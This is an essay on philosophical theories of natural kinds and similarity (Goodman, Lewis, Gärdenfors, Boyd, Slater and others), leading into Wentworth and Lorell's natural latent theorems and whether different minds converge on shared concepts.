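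One might hope to say simply that green things really are alike and grue things aren't. Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, tries to take that option away. His seven objections range over pictures, metaphors and musical performances, but the argument that bears on categories goes roughly like this:

1. Any two things have some property in common, and no two things have all their properties in common. So "similar" can't mean sharing at least one property, which would make everything similar to everything, or sharing all of them, which would make nothing similar to anything else.
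2. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because every pair shares the same number (Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem makes the same point).
3. To compare two pairs of things, then, somebody has to pick out the properties that matter and decide how much each one matters.
4. What matters varies with the person and the occasion.
5. Once somebody names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. To say that two bags are similar in being red is just to say that both are red.

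If this is right, similarity can't explain why we group things as we do, because we have to decide which properties count before we can judge similarity.

Goodman supports the fourth step with the example of suitcases at an airport. A bystander might compare them by colour and shape, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where they are going. He also describes three glasses, one of water, one of hydrochloric acid, which is also colourless, and one of water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. From appearance, most people would say the two colourless liquids are more alike, but to someone who is thirsty, the two glasses of water are more alike.

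Even when things differ along a single scale, there can be more than one way to judge how similar they are. Middle C vibrates about 262 times a second, the D next to it about 294, and the C an octave higher about 523. Middle C is much closer in frequency to D than to the higher C, but musicians give the two Cs the same name because they sound alike in another way.

His objection to basing prediction on similarity is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose three measurements give the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). If the next one is like the others in lying on the line y = x, it will be (4, 4). But the first three points also lie on every curve of the form

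y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At x = 4 the curve has the value 4 + 6c, so with a suitable c it passes through any value at all. Whatever the next measurement turns out to be, it will resemble the earlier ones in some way. "The future will be like the past" is therefore true and useless until someone says in which way.

I think we have to accept most of this, but it doesn't follow that all respects of similarity are equally good. In the example of the glasses, thirst explains why the drinker cares what is in them, but the drinker's interests don't affect which glass burns the throat. Someone who insisted on grouping the glasses by colour would be dangerously mistaken about the world.

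The grue puzzle is about predictions that nobody can check yet. Suppose people examine 50 emeralds after t and all are green. A grue-speaker would have to record them all as bleen, and anyone who had predicted that they would be grue would have been wrong 50 times. We can't tell from the facts in advance which vocabulary to trust, but the facts eventually count against some predictions.

Goodman leaves some room for objective measurement. If psychologists use many methods to map how alike people find different colours or notes, and the maps agree closely, he would accept the result as a standard measure of similarity. He adds that the psychologists would have created this measure in the laboratory rather than found one that already governed ordinary judgements. He also says it covers only one quality at a time, so we can't use it to decide how to weigh a bird's colour against its shape.

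Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman and proposes replacing "natural kind" with "relevant kind", partly because "natural" is an odd word for musical works and types of machinery. But he grants that facts about nature can make a kind relevant. That concession matters more to the natural abstraction hypothesis than the name does, since its supporters want to count "car" as a natural abstraction as well as "tree". The hypothesis needs the same facts to make the same kinds relevant to many different minds.

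### Properties that are natural in themselves

The philosopher David Lewis rejected Goodman's view that people have to decide which properties matter for similarity. In work from 1983 onwards, he accepted that there is a property for every collection of things, however miscellaneous, but held that only a small minority of properties are natural. Mass and electric charge are the usual candidates for perfectly natural properties. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. For Lewis, two things are objectively similar if they share natural properties, so how much each property matters doesn't depend on us.

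Lewis explicitly denied that psychology plays any part in making a property natural. *Conceptual spaces* (Scholz and Vosgerau 2025) quotes a passage in which he rejects the idea that a property could be more natural because human thoughts are about it. He wants naturalness to help explain how thoughts and words come to be about one thing and not another, so it cannot depend on what people think about.

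Suppose a speaker has so far used "green" only for things examined before t. This use fits the hypotheses that the word means green and that it means grue equally well. The speaker's habits and intentions don't obviously settle which it means, since we can describe those in grue-like terms too. Lewis proposes that a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use well enough. On his view, "green" means green because green is more natural than grue. This would also explain how two people who learned a word from different examples can mean the same thing by it. If it worked for machines, a system trained on human text would more easily come to use words with the meanings we give them.

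Lewis also uses natural properties to define laws of nature. For him, the laws are the axioms of the system that best combines simplicity with information about what happens. Without some limit on vocabulary, one could invent a predicate F that applies to things only in a world exactly like ours. "Everything is F" would then be a very short theory from which every truth about the world follows. Lewis rules this out by requiring the axioms to use only words for natural properties.

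Some of his successors think that is more than we need. As Scholz and Vosgerau report, Markus Schrenk and, separately, Jonathan Cohen and Craig Callender proposed starting from whatever predicates a science already uses and looking for the best system in those terms. The world still constrains the choice of predicates, because a poor choice will never yield a good system. This approach relies on evidence without requiring a list of privileged properties, but it allows different sciences to have different best systems, which may not agree.

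Lewis considered deriving naturalness from something else, such as universals, but he was also prepared to take it as basic. If it is basic, nothing further explains why green is more natural than grue. There is also no obvious way to find out which properties are natural. A physicist who used grue-like counterparts of mass and charge could match every observation made before t, so those observations can't show which set of properties is the natural one. Lewis can't settle the question by saying that physicists are entitled to prefer the simpler theory, because a theory's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it, and the vocabulary is what is in dispute.

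It is also unclear why naturalness should help with prediction. Even if green is the natural property, later emeralds could still be blue. To expect green emeralds because green is natural, one must also assume that nature's regularities involve natural properties, which is the assumption Goodman was asking about.

The most awkward problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis is that everyday categories are so far removed from fundamental physics. Mass and charge may well be natural, but nobody can define "bird" in terms of them, and any such definition would be enormously long. Many categories that nobody uses might have shorter definitions. So even if Lewis is right about fundamental physics, his account gives little reason to think that birds, trees and cars are privileged categories.

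### Concepts as regions of a space

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist and philosopher, starts instead with how people perceive things. In his theory, a concept is a region of a "conceptual space", much like a cluster in Yudkowsky's picture, and the dimensions of the space are qualities. The dimensions of colour are hue, saturation (how vivid a colour is) and brightness. Researchers can ask people how alike various colours look, then find the arrangement of points whose distances best match the answers.

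Gärdenfors's criterion for a natural property is convexity. A region is convex if every point between any two of its points is also in it. A disc is convex but a ring isn't, because the middle of the hole lies between opposite sides. Green is convex because any shade between two greens is also green. Gärdenfors tests grue by adding time as a dimension. Grue then isn't convex, because its region consists of the greens before t and the blues after t, and points between the two parts belong to neither.

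There is a neat reason to expect convex concepts. Suppose people remember one typical example of each category and assign every new item to the nearest example. With ordinary straight-line distance, a point x is nearer to example p than to example q if

|x − p|² < |x − q|²

The |x|² terms cancel, leaving 2x · (q − p) < |q|² − |p|². This inequality holds for all the points on one side of a straight boundary. Each category is the intersection of regions like this, so it is always convex.

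But the derivation works for any examples. If we place three points at random in the colour space and assign every colour to the nearest one, we get three convex categories that nobody would use. So convexity may rule some concepts out, but it doesn't determine which of the rest are natural. Igor Douven and Gärdenfors later added requirements such as informativeness and economy, arguing that creatures with limited memories need a good balance between them.

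Convexity also depends on the geometry. Score birds from 1 to 3 for wing length and for mass, and consider the category of birds whose two scores are equal, from small birds at (1, 1) to large ones at (3, 3). A point is between two others if going through it makes the trip no longer. With straight-line distance, only points on the diagonal are between (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the category is convex. But for qualities that people can attend to separately, psychologists often prefer "city-block" distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension. The city-block distance from (1, 1) to (3, 3) is 4, and it is still 4 if you go through (3, 1). So a long-winged, light bird is now between the two, and the category isn't convex. This is a concern for anyone looking for categories in correlated attributes, because a correlation between wing length and mass puts birds along a diagonal.

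A change of dimensions can even make grue count as natural. If green is at 2 and blue at 4 on a scale of hue, we can define a new scale that equals hue before t and 6 minus hue afterwards. Grue things stay at 2 on this scale, so they form an unbroken band, while green things jump from 2 to 4. Gärdenfors raised this problem himself in 1990, asking whether people could just choose a space that made their favourite properties natural. His answer is that the space has to match the similarities people actually perceive. This excludes the new scale, but it makes naturalness depend on human perception.

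Scholz and Vosgerau criticize the theory on this point in the journal *Synthese*. They argue that convexity and economy are signs that a concept is easy for a mind to use, a property they call "cognitive sparseness", and not that it is natural. Their main evidence is that the theory can't separate natural kinds from fictional ones. "Unicorn" is as tidy a concept as "horse", and its region of the space can be just as convex, even though unicorns don't exist.

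Gärdenfors does think the world shapes our concepts. He holds that they adapt to reality as we succeed or fail in dealing with it, and that our ancestors would have died if theirs had been badly adapted. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that, on this account, the world shapes our concepts only by helping or frustrating our needs. Their objection seems right to me, and Quine's evolutionary argument has the same problem.

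One could revise the theory to require that a natural concept cover a region where real things are crowded together, with few things around its edges, which would rule out the concept of a unicorn. Gärdenfors already does part of this for concepts like "bird", which he describes as a set of regions on several groups of dimensions, plus information about how those regions are correlated. But the requirement brings back the problem of scale, because stretching a dimension can create or remove a gap.

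Douven also considers the problem that two different ways of dividing up a space might be equally good. For example, rotating a well-divided space can give another division that is just as good. He replies that the best divisions are still a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Scholz and Vosgerau don't see why the theory needs a unique answer, since most realists now accept several ways of organising nature. A theory of how people think may not need one, but the natural abstraction hypothesis does, because otherwise two minds could each have one of the few best divisions and still not share a concept.

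Scholz and Vosgerau's own proposal, "ecological empiricism", is that natural concepts are the ones revealed by interaction with the real world. The emphasis on interaction is right, but the proposal still needs a way to tell a category that interaction has revealed from one that merely suits the creature, like the hawk's category of banded snakes.

### What a defender of real categories has to supply

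To answer Goodman's argument, a defender of objective similarity must name the respects in which members of a category are alike, and give a reason for choosing them other than that they produce the category. The best available reason is that the category predicts properties that nobody used to define it. Khalidi takes an example from John Stuart Mill, who complained that Linnaeus classified plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, although plants with the same number had hardly anything else in common. A botanist can discover this by looking at the plants, and describing them differently will not make their roots and leaves match. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, goes further and identifies the naturalness of a kind with how well it supports such predictions.

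The predictions address the grue problem only if they cover conditions in which rival categories imply different results. Examining a thousand more emeralds before t would not help distinguish green from grue. Similarly, studying a thousand more birds from one forest can't show that a category will hold on another continent, or for an observer who measures something other than wings and feathers.

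However, different minds can use different categories that each predict well. The hawk's category predicts danger well enough for a hawk, but a biologist who studies venom has good reason to split it. A defender of natural abstractions therefore has to show that creatures with different needs and senses would still do best with the same category. The defender also can't start by assuming that these creatures divide their observations into the same features.

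## What turns a cluster of properties into a natural kind

Anyone can make up a class by listing properties, such as "red round things", but its members may have nothing else in common. Members of some other classes share many properties beyond those used to identify them. Mill gives the example of water, which we recognise by a few properties but which has innumerable others. He called such a class a Kind. Magnus (2014), in *John Stuart Mill on taxonomy and natural kinds*, quotes his definition, on which a Kind differs from every other class in "an indeterminate multitude of properties not derivable from one another".

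The words "not derivable" matter because we learn nothing new from a property we could have derived. Anyone who knows that an object weighs one kilogram can work out that it weighs about 2.2 pounds. So we have to test a category on attributes that nobody used to make it, and Linnaeus's stamen groups failed that test. Khalidi, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a similar problem with intelligence tests. If "intelligence" means whatever an IQ test measures, the test can't be wrong, so psychologists can check it only if intelligence has other properties that the test doesn't measure.

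Nobody can check indefinitely many properties, but each new property checked is another test of the category. Mill doesn't say what causes the properties to occur together. He thought causes link earlier events to later ones, whereas the properties of a Kind exist at the same time, so Magnus reads Mill's Kinds as regularities without underlying causes. Later philosophers mostly agree with Mill that natural kinds support predictions, but they disagree about what must be true of the world for those predictions to succeed.

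### Two drawers of birds

A correlation can be perfect in the data and still be useless for prediction. For example, a museum collector might catch birds on two islands. On the north island, half the birds produce a hormone as they grow that gives them bright feathers, a long tail and a loud call. The rest are dull, short-tailed and quiet. On the south island, each of these features develops independently in half the birds, so all eight combinations are equally common. The collector keeps every bird caught in the north, but in the south keeps only those with all three showy features or none, and releases the other three-quarters.

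Suppose each island's museum drawer holds 50 showy birds and 50 plain ones, and the two tables of features are identical. In both drawers, any two features share one bit of information, a clustering method finds the same groups, and a hidden type like the one in Davis's factory fits equally well. But a bright, long-tailed bird in the southern forest has only an even chance of having a loud call.

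Measuring a new feature may help tell the two cases apart. If the hormone also thickens bones, the showy northern birds will have thicker bones than the plain ones. The southern drawer should have no such difference, because the collector never looked at bones. This check can mislead in either direction, since a long tail might need thicker bones on any island, and the hormone might affect only the three features. Catching more birds without the collector's rule would be a better test.

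### Mechanism, stability and causal order

In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) discusses a case where a roulette ball lands on red a hundred times in a row, and we have watched the first fifty spins. "All hundred spins land on red" is true, and it explains why we have seen only red. But if we know the wheel is unbiased, we still aren't justified in expecting red on the next spin. Many philosophers conclude that something must hold the properties of a kind together.

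In Richard Boyd's influential account, a natural kind is a set of properties that often occur together, plus the mechanisms that make them do so. Boyd calls this a "homeostatic property cluster". Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature and other conditions steady. A member of a kind can lack some of the properties. For example, penguins are birds but can't fly. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* restates "occur together" in terms of information, partly to include species whose members come in several forms.

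Correlation alone is therefore not enough for Boyd. The northern birds qualify because the hormone produces their features jointly. They wouldn't qualify under Hilary Kornblith's popular summary of Boyd, which requires properties that "work to maintain and reinforce each other", because a loud call does nothing to lengthen a tail. Magnus quotes this summary in *NK≠HPC* and argues that it differs from Boyd's own account.

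The southern birds are harder to rule out as a natural kind than they look. Their features go together in the drawer because of the collector's rule. Boyd's supporters might say that a proper mechanism has to act on the birds themselves, not just affect which ones reach the drawer. But Boyd counts natural selection among the mechanisms that hold a species together, and selection also works by removing individuals. If hawks killed every southern chick with a mixture of features, the adults in the forest would look just like the birds in the drawer, and we could safely predict a bird's call from its tail. The difference is that the hawks, unlike the collector, would also filter the birds we meet in future.

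This suggests, as Slater holds, that what matters is whether the cluster will last. He argues that a mechanism alone isn't enough to make it last. For example, the thermostat in his guest room keeps the temperature steady only while the wiring works. He could build a robot to switch the thermostat back on, but then something would have to keep the robot running.

He also argues that a cluster can last without a mechanism. One of his examples, from the philosopher Marc Lange, is the belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American ancestry have blood type O or A. The explanation is that they descend from a small band that crossed from Siberia, and nobody in it happened to carry the allele for type B. A slightly warmer winter twelve thousand years ago might have changed that, but a doctor doesn't need to consider this when treating a patient today. The band was also a sample,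 drawn once by accident, and it supports predictions about today's patients because they descend from it.

Slater calls the stability he has in mind "cliquish". If Peg, Quinn and Ralph always go about with Sarah and Tim, then seeing the first three at the mall is good reason to expect the other two, however long they all stay. More exactly, let φx mean that x has a good number of the properties in a cluster, and let φ₁x, φ₂x and so on mean that x has some particular few of them. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many such selections and for every x,

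p □→ [(φ₁x ⇒ φx) ∧ (φ₂x ⇒ φx) ∧ …]

Here ⇒ means "makes it probable that", and p □→ means "if p had been true, it would still have been the case that". The formula must hold for every supposition p that is relevant to the field of study and compatible with these links and the laws of nature. It must also hold when we nest one such supposition inside another.

On this account, a correlation with no known cause can be enough for a natural kind if it would survive the relevant changes. Suppose the northern hormone fails in cold springs, and the three features then develop separately. The showy birds may be a kind for a biologist who studies a few warm years but not for one who studies a century, even though the birds have the same mechanism in both cases.

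The southern birds are not a kind for anyone who studies the forest, because a bird there with two showy features has an even chance of having the third. But a museum cataloguer who handles only the drawer could safely write "loud" on the torn label of a bright, long-tailed bird, and that inference would have held whichever birds the collector had caught. Slater allows a field to be as narrow as a single research project, and lets each field decide how many properties a kind needs. So his conditions don't clearly rule out a kind in the drawer for the cataloguer. Two cataloguers working independently would agree about it, although the forest contains no such division.

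Khalidi (2018), in *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, gives a reason to reject the southern grouping even for the cataloguer. He agrees with Slater that a kind doesn't always need a mechanism to keep its properties in balance, but he thinks a few core properties must cause the rest. In gold, for example, having 79 protons determines how an atom's electrons are arranged, and that arrangement largely explains gold's colour and melting point. The hormone plays the same part on the north island. In the southern drawer, the features cause the collector to keep a bird, but nothing causes them to occur together in the bird. Even a lasting correlation is therefore not enough for Khalidi. He would apparently also have to exclude the birds that the hawks leave alive, although we could make good predictions about them.

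Knowing the causes of a cluster helps predict what happens when somebody interferes with it. Suppose a keeper on the north island dyes a plain bird's feathers and glues on a longer tail. Someone who relied on the cluster alone would wrongly expect a loud call. Someone who knew about the hormone would avoid this mistake, and would also know that giving the hormone to a chick might produce a loud call. Slater can accept this, since he thinks looking for mechanisms is often a good way to find out whether a cluster is stable. He only denies that a mechanism belongs in the definition of a kind.

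The natural abstraction hypothesis requires at least Slater's kind of stability, because minds that learn in different times and places must find the same cluster. It also requires the cluster to be stable across a wide range of fields, since two minds might otherwise agree only because they had studied the same few specimens.

### Where a mechanism begins and ends

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, objected in 2009 that Boyd's mechanisms don't settle where one kind stops and another starts. He argued that "human perspectives and conventions" enter into deciding what counts as one mechanism. On the north island, the mechanism might be the hormone alone or the hormone and the gland that makes it. A bird that became showy after a hormone injection belongs with the other showy birds only if the mechanism is the hormone alone.

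Buckner's *Transitional Gradation in the Mind* summarises Craver's own example, the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Scientists can describe it with pictures of the tissue, diagrams of how information flows, or computational models. Descriptions at different levels of abstraction support different decisions about how much to include under "memory".

Boyd's account also faces a regress. The liver cells in Slater's body and those in his wife's body depend on separate mechanisms. To count all of them as one kind of cell, Boyd has to count the mechanisms as one kind of mechanism. If that requires another shared mechanism, the same question arises about that one, and so on. The regress might stop at something with a simple defining structure, but Slater doubts that it always does, because biological categories tend to be just as varied at lower levels.

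In reply, Slater stops defining kinds by their mechanisms and asks only whether the cluster is stable. That ends the regress, though a field's interests still influence which suppositions it treats as relevant. Slater accepts this, but says that once a field has set its standards, scientists can still be mistaken about whether the properties cluster stably enough to meet them.

This response seems right, at least where the disagreement is about borderline members. The birds that grew up showy in the north still belong together whether or not we count the gland as part of the mechanism, and changing where we draw the mechanism's boundaries can't make tails predict calls in the southern forest. Craver's objection is stronger in cases like memory, where a different description could change much of the category.

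### Kinds that shade into one another

Even if everyone agrees about the mechanism, there may be no gap between one kind and the next. Buckner uses "transitional gradation" for cases in which a systematic process, such as evolution or learning, produces a series of intermediate forms between two supposed kinds. For example, neighbouring populations of gulls around the Arctic can interbreed, but the populations at the two ends of the chain can't. If the intermediate forms are common and important, any rule about how similar the members of a kind must be is arbitrary, and knowing more facts wouldn't change that.

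He illustrates this with two ways people represent categories. A prototype gives most weight to typical features. An ideal model gives most weight to the features that best serve some goal, so the ideal diet food has no calories, although typical diet foods have some. In 1985, Lawrence Barsalou tested whether people use typical features for categories like "mammal" and ideal features for categories like "restaurants to eat at". Both kinds of feature influenced people's judgements about all the categories he studied, and their relative weight depended partly on experience. Later researchers confirmed the basic finding with tree experts, bird experts and fishermen, among others.

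Buckner argues that a defender of two separate kinds can't ignore the mixed cases as exceptions, because psychologists need them to explain how a novice gradually becomes an expert. Combining prototypes and ideal models into one kind doesn't help much either, if its members share only that their features are "typical or ideal".

The best reply is that a single mechanism may produce the whole range. Some computer models suggest that a learner trying to reduce its prediction errors will rely on typical features at first, and on ideal ones after more practice at telling the same things apart. The surface features would then vary smoothly while the mechanism stayed the same. Buckner considers this a milder problem than if the mechanism also varied gradually, but he suspects that it does. Experts also acquire new ways of learning, so their mechanisms seem to change gradually.

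A lack of gaps also matters less if we are looking for a quantity rather than a category. Suppose the northern hormone varied smoothly from none to a great deal, and brightness, tail length and loudness all rose with it. Two biologists might draw the line between showy and plain birds in different places, and neither would be wrong. But a bird's tail length would still predict how loud its call is, and both biologists could use the same scale. The natural abstraction hypothesis can allow for such quantities, since a gear's rotation speed is one too. The lack of gaps is more of a problem for the claim that natural abstractions match human concepts, since many of those concepts are named categories.

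### Several real divisions, or none

John Dupré holds that there are a great many natural kinds and that they often cut across one another, a view he calls "promiscuous realism". Khalidi explains that, on this view, there may be more natural kinds than human categories can capture, and different communities may pick out different ones.

Suppose that the northern birds hatch early or late in the season, whether or not they produce the hormone, and that hatching date affects how much fat they store and when they moult. We can now sort the birds by hormone or by hatching date. Neither grouping is a subdivision of the other, and each predicts things the other doesn't. It is hard to see why only one should be real.

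Dupré's view doesn't make every grouping real. Khalidi mentions "round and green things", such as Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls, which have nothing else in common. The two groupings of northern birds also don't contradict each other, because one description can include both the hormone and the hatching date. A realist who wants one true description of the birds can therefore accept Dupré's point. But a mind with limited memory or senses may have to leave out either the hormone or the date.

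Dupré is a pluralist. Pluralists think the world contains several real divisions, and that our interests help determine which one we use. Conventionalists think it contains none, and that all the divisions come from our decisions. People sometimes slide from pluralism to conventionalism because both give human interests a role.

Khalidi's example of marriage shows that even a category created by convention need not support conventionalism. Societies decide who counts as married, but in many of them unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, and those differences don't follow from the definition of "married". A conventionalist can reply that such categories are merely useful, but must then explain why they are so much more useful than others.

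Buckner quotes Boyd as saying that "we and the world jointly legislate" natural kinds. Slater goes further towards conventionalism. He thinks some clusters are kinds only from the point of view of a particular field, and he isn't sure philosophers should be looking for a realist account. But he insists that people can't create divisions in nature just by defining them.

Slater also mentions that Mill's contemporary William Whewell considered a classification natural if different systems of classification arrive at the same categories. Slater thinks this idea doesn't help explain the status of electrons, but it is close to Wentworth's reason for preferring "mammal" to "fish" as a category for whales.

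If conventionalism were true, nothing in the world would lead different minds to converge on the same categories, and the natural abstraction hypothesis would fail. Pluralism allows convergence but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a parasite that feeds on chicks might respond only to hatching dates, while a hawk that hunts by sight might respond only to bright feathers. Each would track a real division among the same birds, but they would share no concept.

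## Proofs that different observers must share a concept

The hawk and the parasite share no concept because they respond to different things about the birds. John Wentworth's mathematical work starts from a case that should be easier for the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which two observers predict exactly the same things. Even these observers may not share concepts, since identical predictions can come from different latent variables. Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell found the condition under which anyone who knows one observer's latent variable can always work out the other's. It took them several attempts, and the earlier ones relied on physical distance, which the final version doesn't use.

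### From distance to redundancy

Wentworth's slides for the Topos Institute, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, define an abstraction of some chunk of the world, X, as a summary f(X) that is as good as X itself for predicting anything far away:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far away from X

The summary for a canister of gas might be its pressure, volume and temperature, because the positions of individual molecules don't affect anyone across the room.

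The definition doesn't explain why small summaries should exist. Wentworth offered an explanation in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version that the nth player hears. Each player hears only the one before, so the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can fall as n grows but can never rise. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit, and far enough down the line each further player loses almost no information about M₀. So in a long enough line, information about M₀ either passes through the later players almost perfectly or disappears.

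Wentworth also showed that perfect transmission requires some quantity that one can calculate from either of two neighbouring messages with the same result, and that carries all the surviving information. He calls this a deterministic constraint. If the players garble the words but always preserve the length of the message, the length is such a quantity.

The same reasoning applies to physical influences, because they have to pass through whatever lies in between. A toaster's heat reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through many layers of air. For an undisturbed box of gas, the layers can be successive moments. Collisions between molecules are chaotic, so any record of where a particular molecule started soon vanishes. But the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay the same from one moment to the next, and these are the quantities physicists use to describe a gas.

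The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an old one, throws the old one away, cuts two more to match each of the new pieces, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, so any single piece from a late round is a poor guide to the original length, but the average of a whole round is much better. The two errors in the first round give the average a variance of σ²/2, the four errors in the second round add σ²/4, and the next round adds σ²/8. The total never exceeds σ², so even after endless rounds the average is as good as one direct measurement of the original string.

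With this approach, the summary may depend on which layers we choose, since the information that reaches the kitchen ceiling may differ from what reaches the floor. Wentworth removed that dependence in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) by asking how many places hold the same information. For example, we can tell how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its metal. To test for redundancy, we discard everything we know about one patch, then draw new values for it at random, using the probabilities that the other patches imply. We repeat this for one patch after another. The rotation speed survives because the remaining patches always determine it, while the vibrations of individual atoms are lost.

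If only two places hold the information, small errors gradually destroy it. If a written record of a coin flip is always right, we can redraw the coin from the record and the record from the coin forever without losing the result. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redrawn value matches the one we drew it from with probability 0.9. After k redraws, the chance that the latest value agrees with the first is (1 + 0.8ᵏ)/2. After ten redraws that is 55%, compared with 50% for guessing.

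More copies make the information last longer. Suppose we have a million independent measurements of a stick, each off by about 1 cm. We redraw the stick's length from the measurements, then redraw all the measurements from the new length. Each round moves their average by about 0.0014 cm, so 100 rounds move it by about 0.014 cm. After a million rounds it has drifted by more than a centimetre, so the information is still eventually lost. To make it last forever, Wentworth had to assume infinitely many measurements, and the result then depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds goes to infinity first.

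His main result was that once we know everything that survives the redrawing, parts of the system that are far apart are independent, whichever layers we use to define "far apart". If we know how fast the gear is turning, we can learn nothing more about the vibrations on one side from those on the other. He concluded that abstractability, the claim that small summaries suffice at a distance, was now "basically proven" for worlds with local laws like ours. But he wrote that he was aiming for a physicist's standard of rigour and expected his proofs to contain subtle errors about infinite limits. I therefore put more weight on the later theorems about natural latents, which need no infinite limits and have very short proofs.

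### Two observers with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they may explain the observations with quite different latent variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob.

The only requirement on each latent variable is mediation, the condition that the observations are independent of each other once the latent variable is known:

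P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ has to account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, as the hidden type in Davis's factory did for colour and shape.

Redundancy is the condition that each observation alone suffices to determine the latent variable. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions.

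Suppose a cloakroom ticket tears into two halves, each with the same printed number and its own random smudges. X₁ is everything on the left half and X₂ everything on the right. The number is a natural latent because we can read it from either half, and once we know it, the smudges on one half don't help us guess anything about the other.

Other summaries of the ticket meet only one of the conditions. The last digit is redundant but doesn't mediate, since the two halves also share the earlier digits. The number together with the smudges on the left half mediates but isn't redundant, since we can't read those smudges from the right half. The full number is both the smallest summary that mediates and the largest one that is redundant.

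This holds for every natural latent because of a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund". By this theorem, a latent variable that mediates determines any latent variable that meets the redundancy condition (a "redund"). *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between the two observations. Any information found at both ends must have gone through the pipe.

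To prove this for two observations, X₁ and X₂, let Λ be the mediator and R the redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Once we know the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. They also always agree, because both equal R. For any possible value r, let p be the probability that R = r given the value of Λ. The probability that both functions give r is p, because they always agree, and also p × p, because they are independent. So p = p², which means that p is 0 or 1. R therefore has only one possible value once we know Λ.

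We can apply this to Alice and Bob. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is redundant. Bob's mediates by assumption, so his determines hers. For example, Bob might file each ticket under its number and its left-hand smudges. Anyone who sees his label can work out Alice's, but not the other way around.

If Bob's latent variable is natural too, the same argument works in the other direction, so each variable determines the other. The two can then differ only by a relabelling, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. The convergence claim needs this kind of uniqueness, which neither convexity nor Lewis's natural properties could supply.

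### Why nothing weaker will do

Alice can't get the same guarantee without the redundancy condition. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable. Once he knows X₁, nothing about X₁ is uncertain, so it is trivially independent of X₂ and mediation holds. He could also use X₂. For Alice's latent variable to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only latent variables with this guarantee, unless we restrict Bob's choices further.

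The same trick shows that "sharing a concept" is meant in a weak sense here. If Bob uses X₁, he has memorised the left half of the ticket, smudges included. We could recover the ticket number from his memory, but he may never use the number or have a separate concept of it.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that real minds will do more than this. A mind with limited room for information will tend to keep the smallest summary that still lets it predict one observation from the other. A mind that must keep working when some of its inputs fail will tend to track information that it can get from any of them. A natural latent meets both needs, since it is the smallest mediator and also contains all the redundant information. That seems plausible to me, particularly for animals and neural networks that have to compress what they see. But it is a separate claim from the theorem, which only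 guarantees that Alice's information is somewhere in Bob's model.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Few observations determine anything exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far each condition fails. The mediation error, ε_med, is the mutual information between X₁ and X₂ that remains once we know Λ. (They write it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but *A visual guide to natural latents* states the conditions entirely in terms of mutual information, which is mathematically equivalent.) The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about R that can remain, on average, after we see just one of the observations. It is therefore the larger of H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂), where H stands for entropy. The bound is

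H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

So if both errors are small, someone who knows the mediator is nearly certain of the redundant variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove this with diagrams, while *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem with mutual information. In that language, we can start by splitting the uncertainty about R into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it wouldn't:

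H(R | Λ) = I(R; X₁ | Λ) + H(R | Λ, X₁)

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone already leaves no more uncertainty than that. For the other term, X₁ can't tell us more about R than it tells us about R and X₂ together:

I(R; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(R; X₁ | Λ, X₂)

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most ε_red, because at most that much uncertainty about R remains once X₂ is known. Adding everything up gives a bound of ε_med + 2ε_red.

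In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a biased coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and the two batches are X₁ and X₂. Once she knows the bias, one batch doesn't help her predict the other, so the bias mediates exactly. The redundant variable is the median of the first batch, meaning whether heads or tails came up more often. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second batch nearly always has the same median, but may not if the coin is close to fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. The mediation error is zero, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about that median.

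A rough estimate explains the 0.058. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol is seriously unsure of the median only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens 6% of the time, and her uncertainty about the median is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The bound is valid but higher than necessary. It includes 0.058 bits for each batch, although the first batch has no error. Counting the two errors separately reduces the bound to 0.058 bits. Approximating the number of heads by a bell curve, I get about 0.04 bits for the remaining uncertainty.

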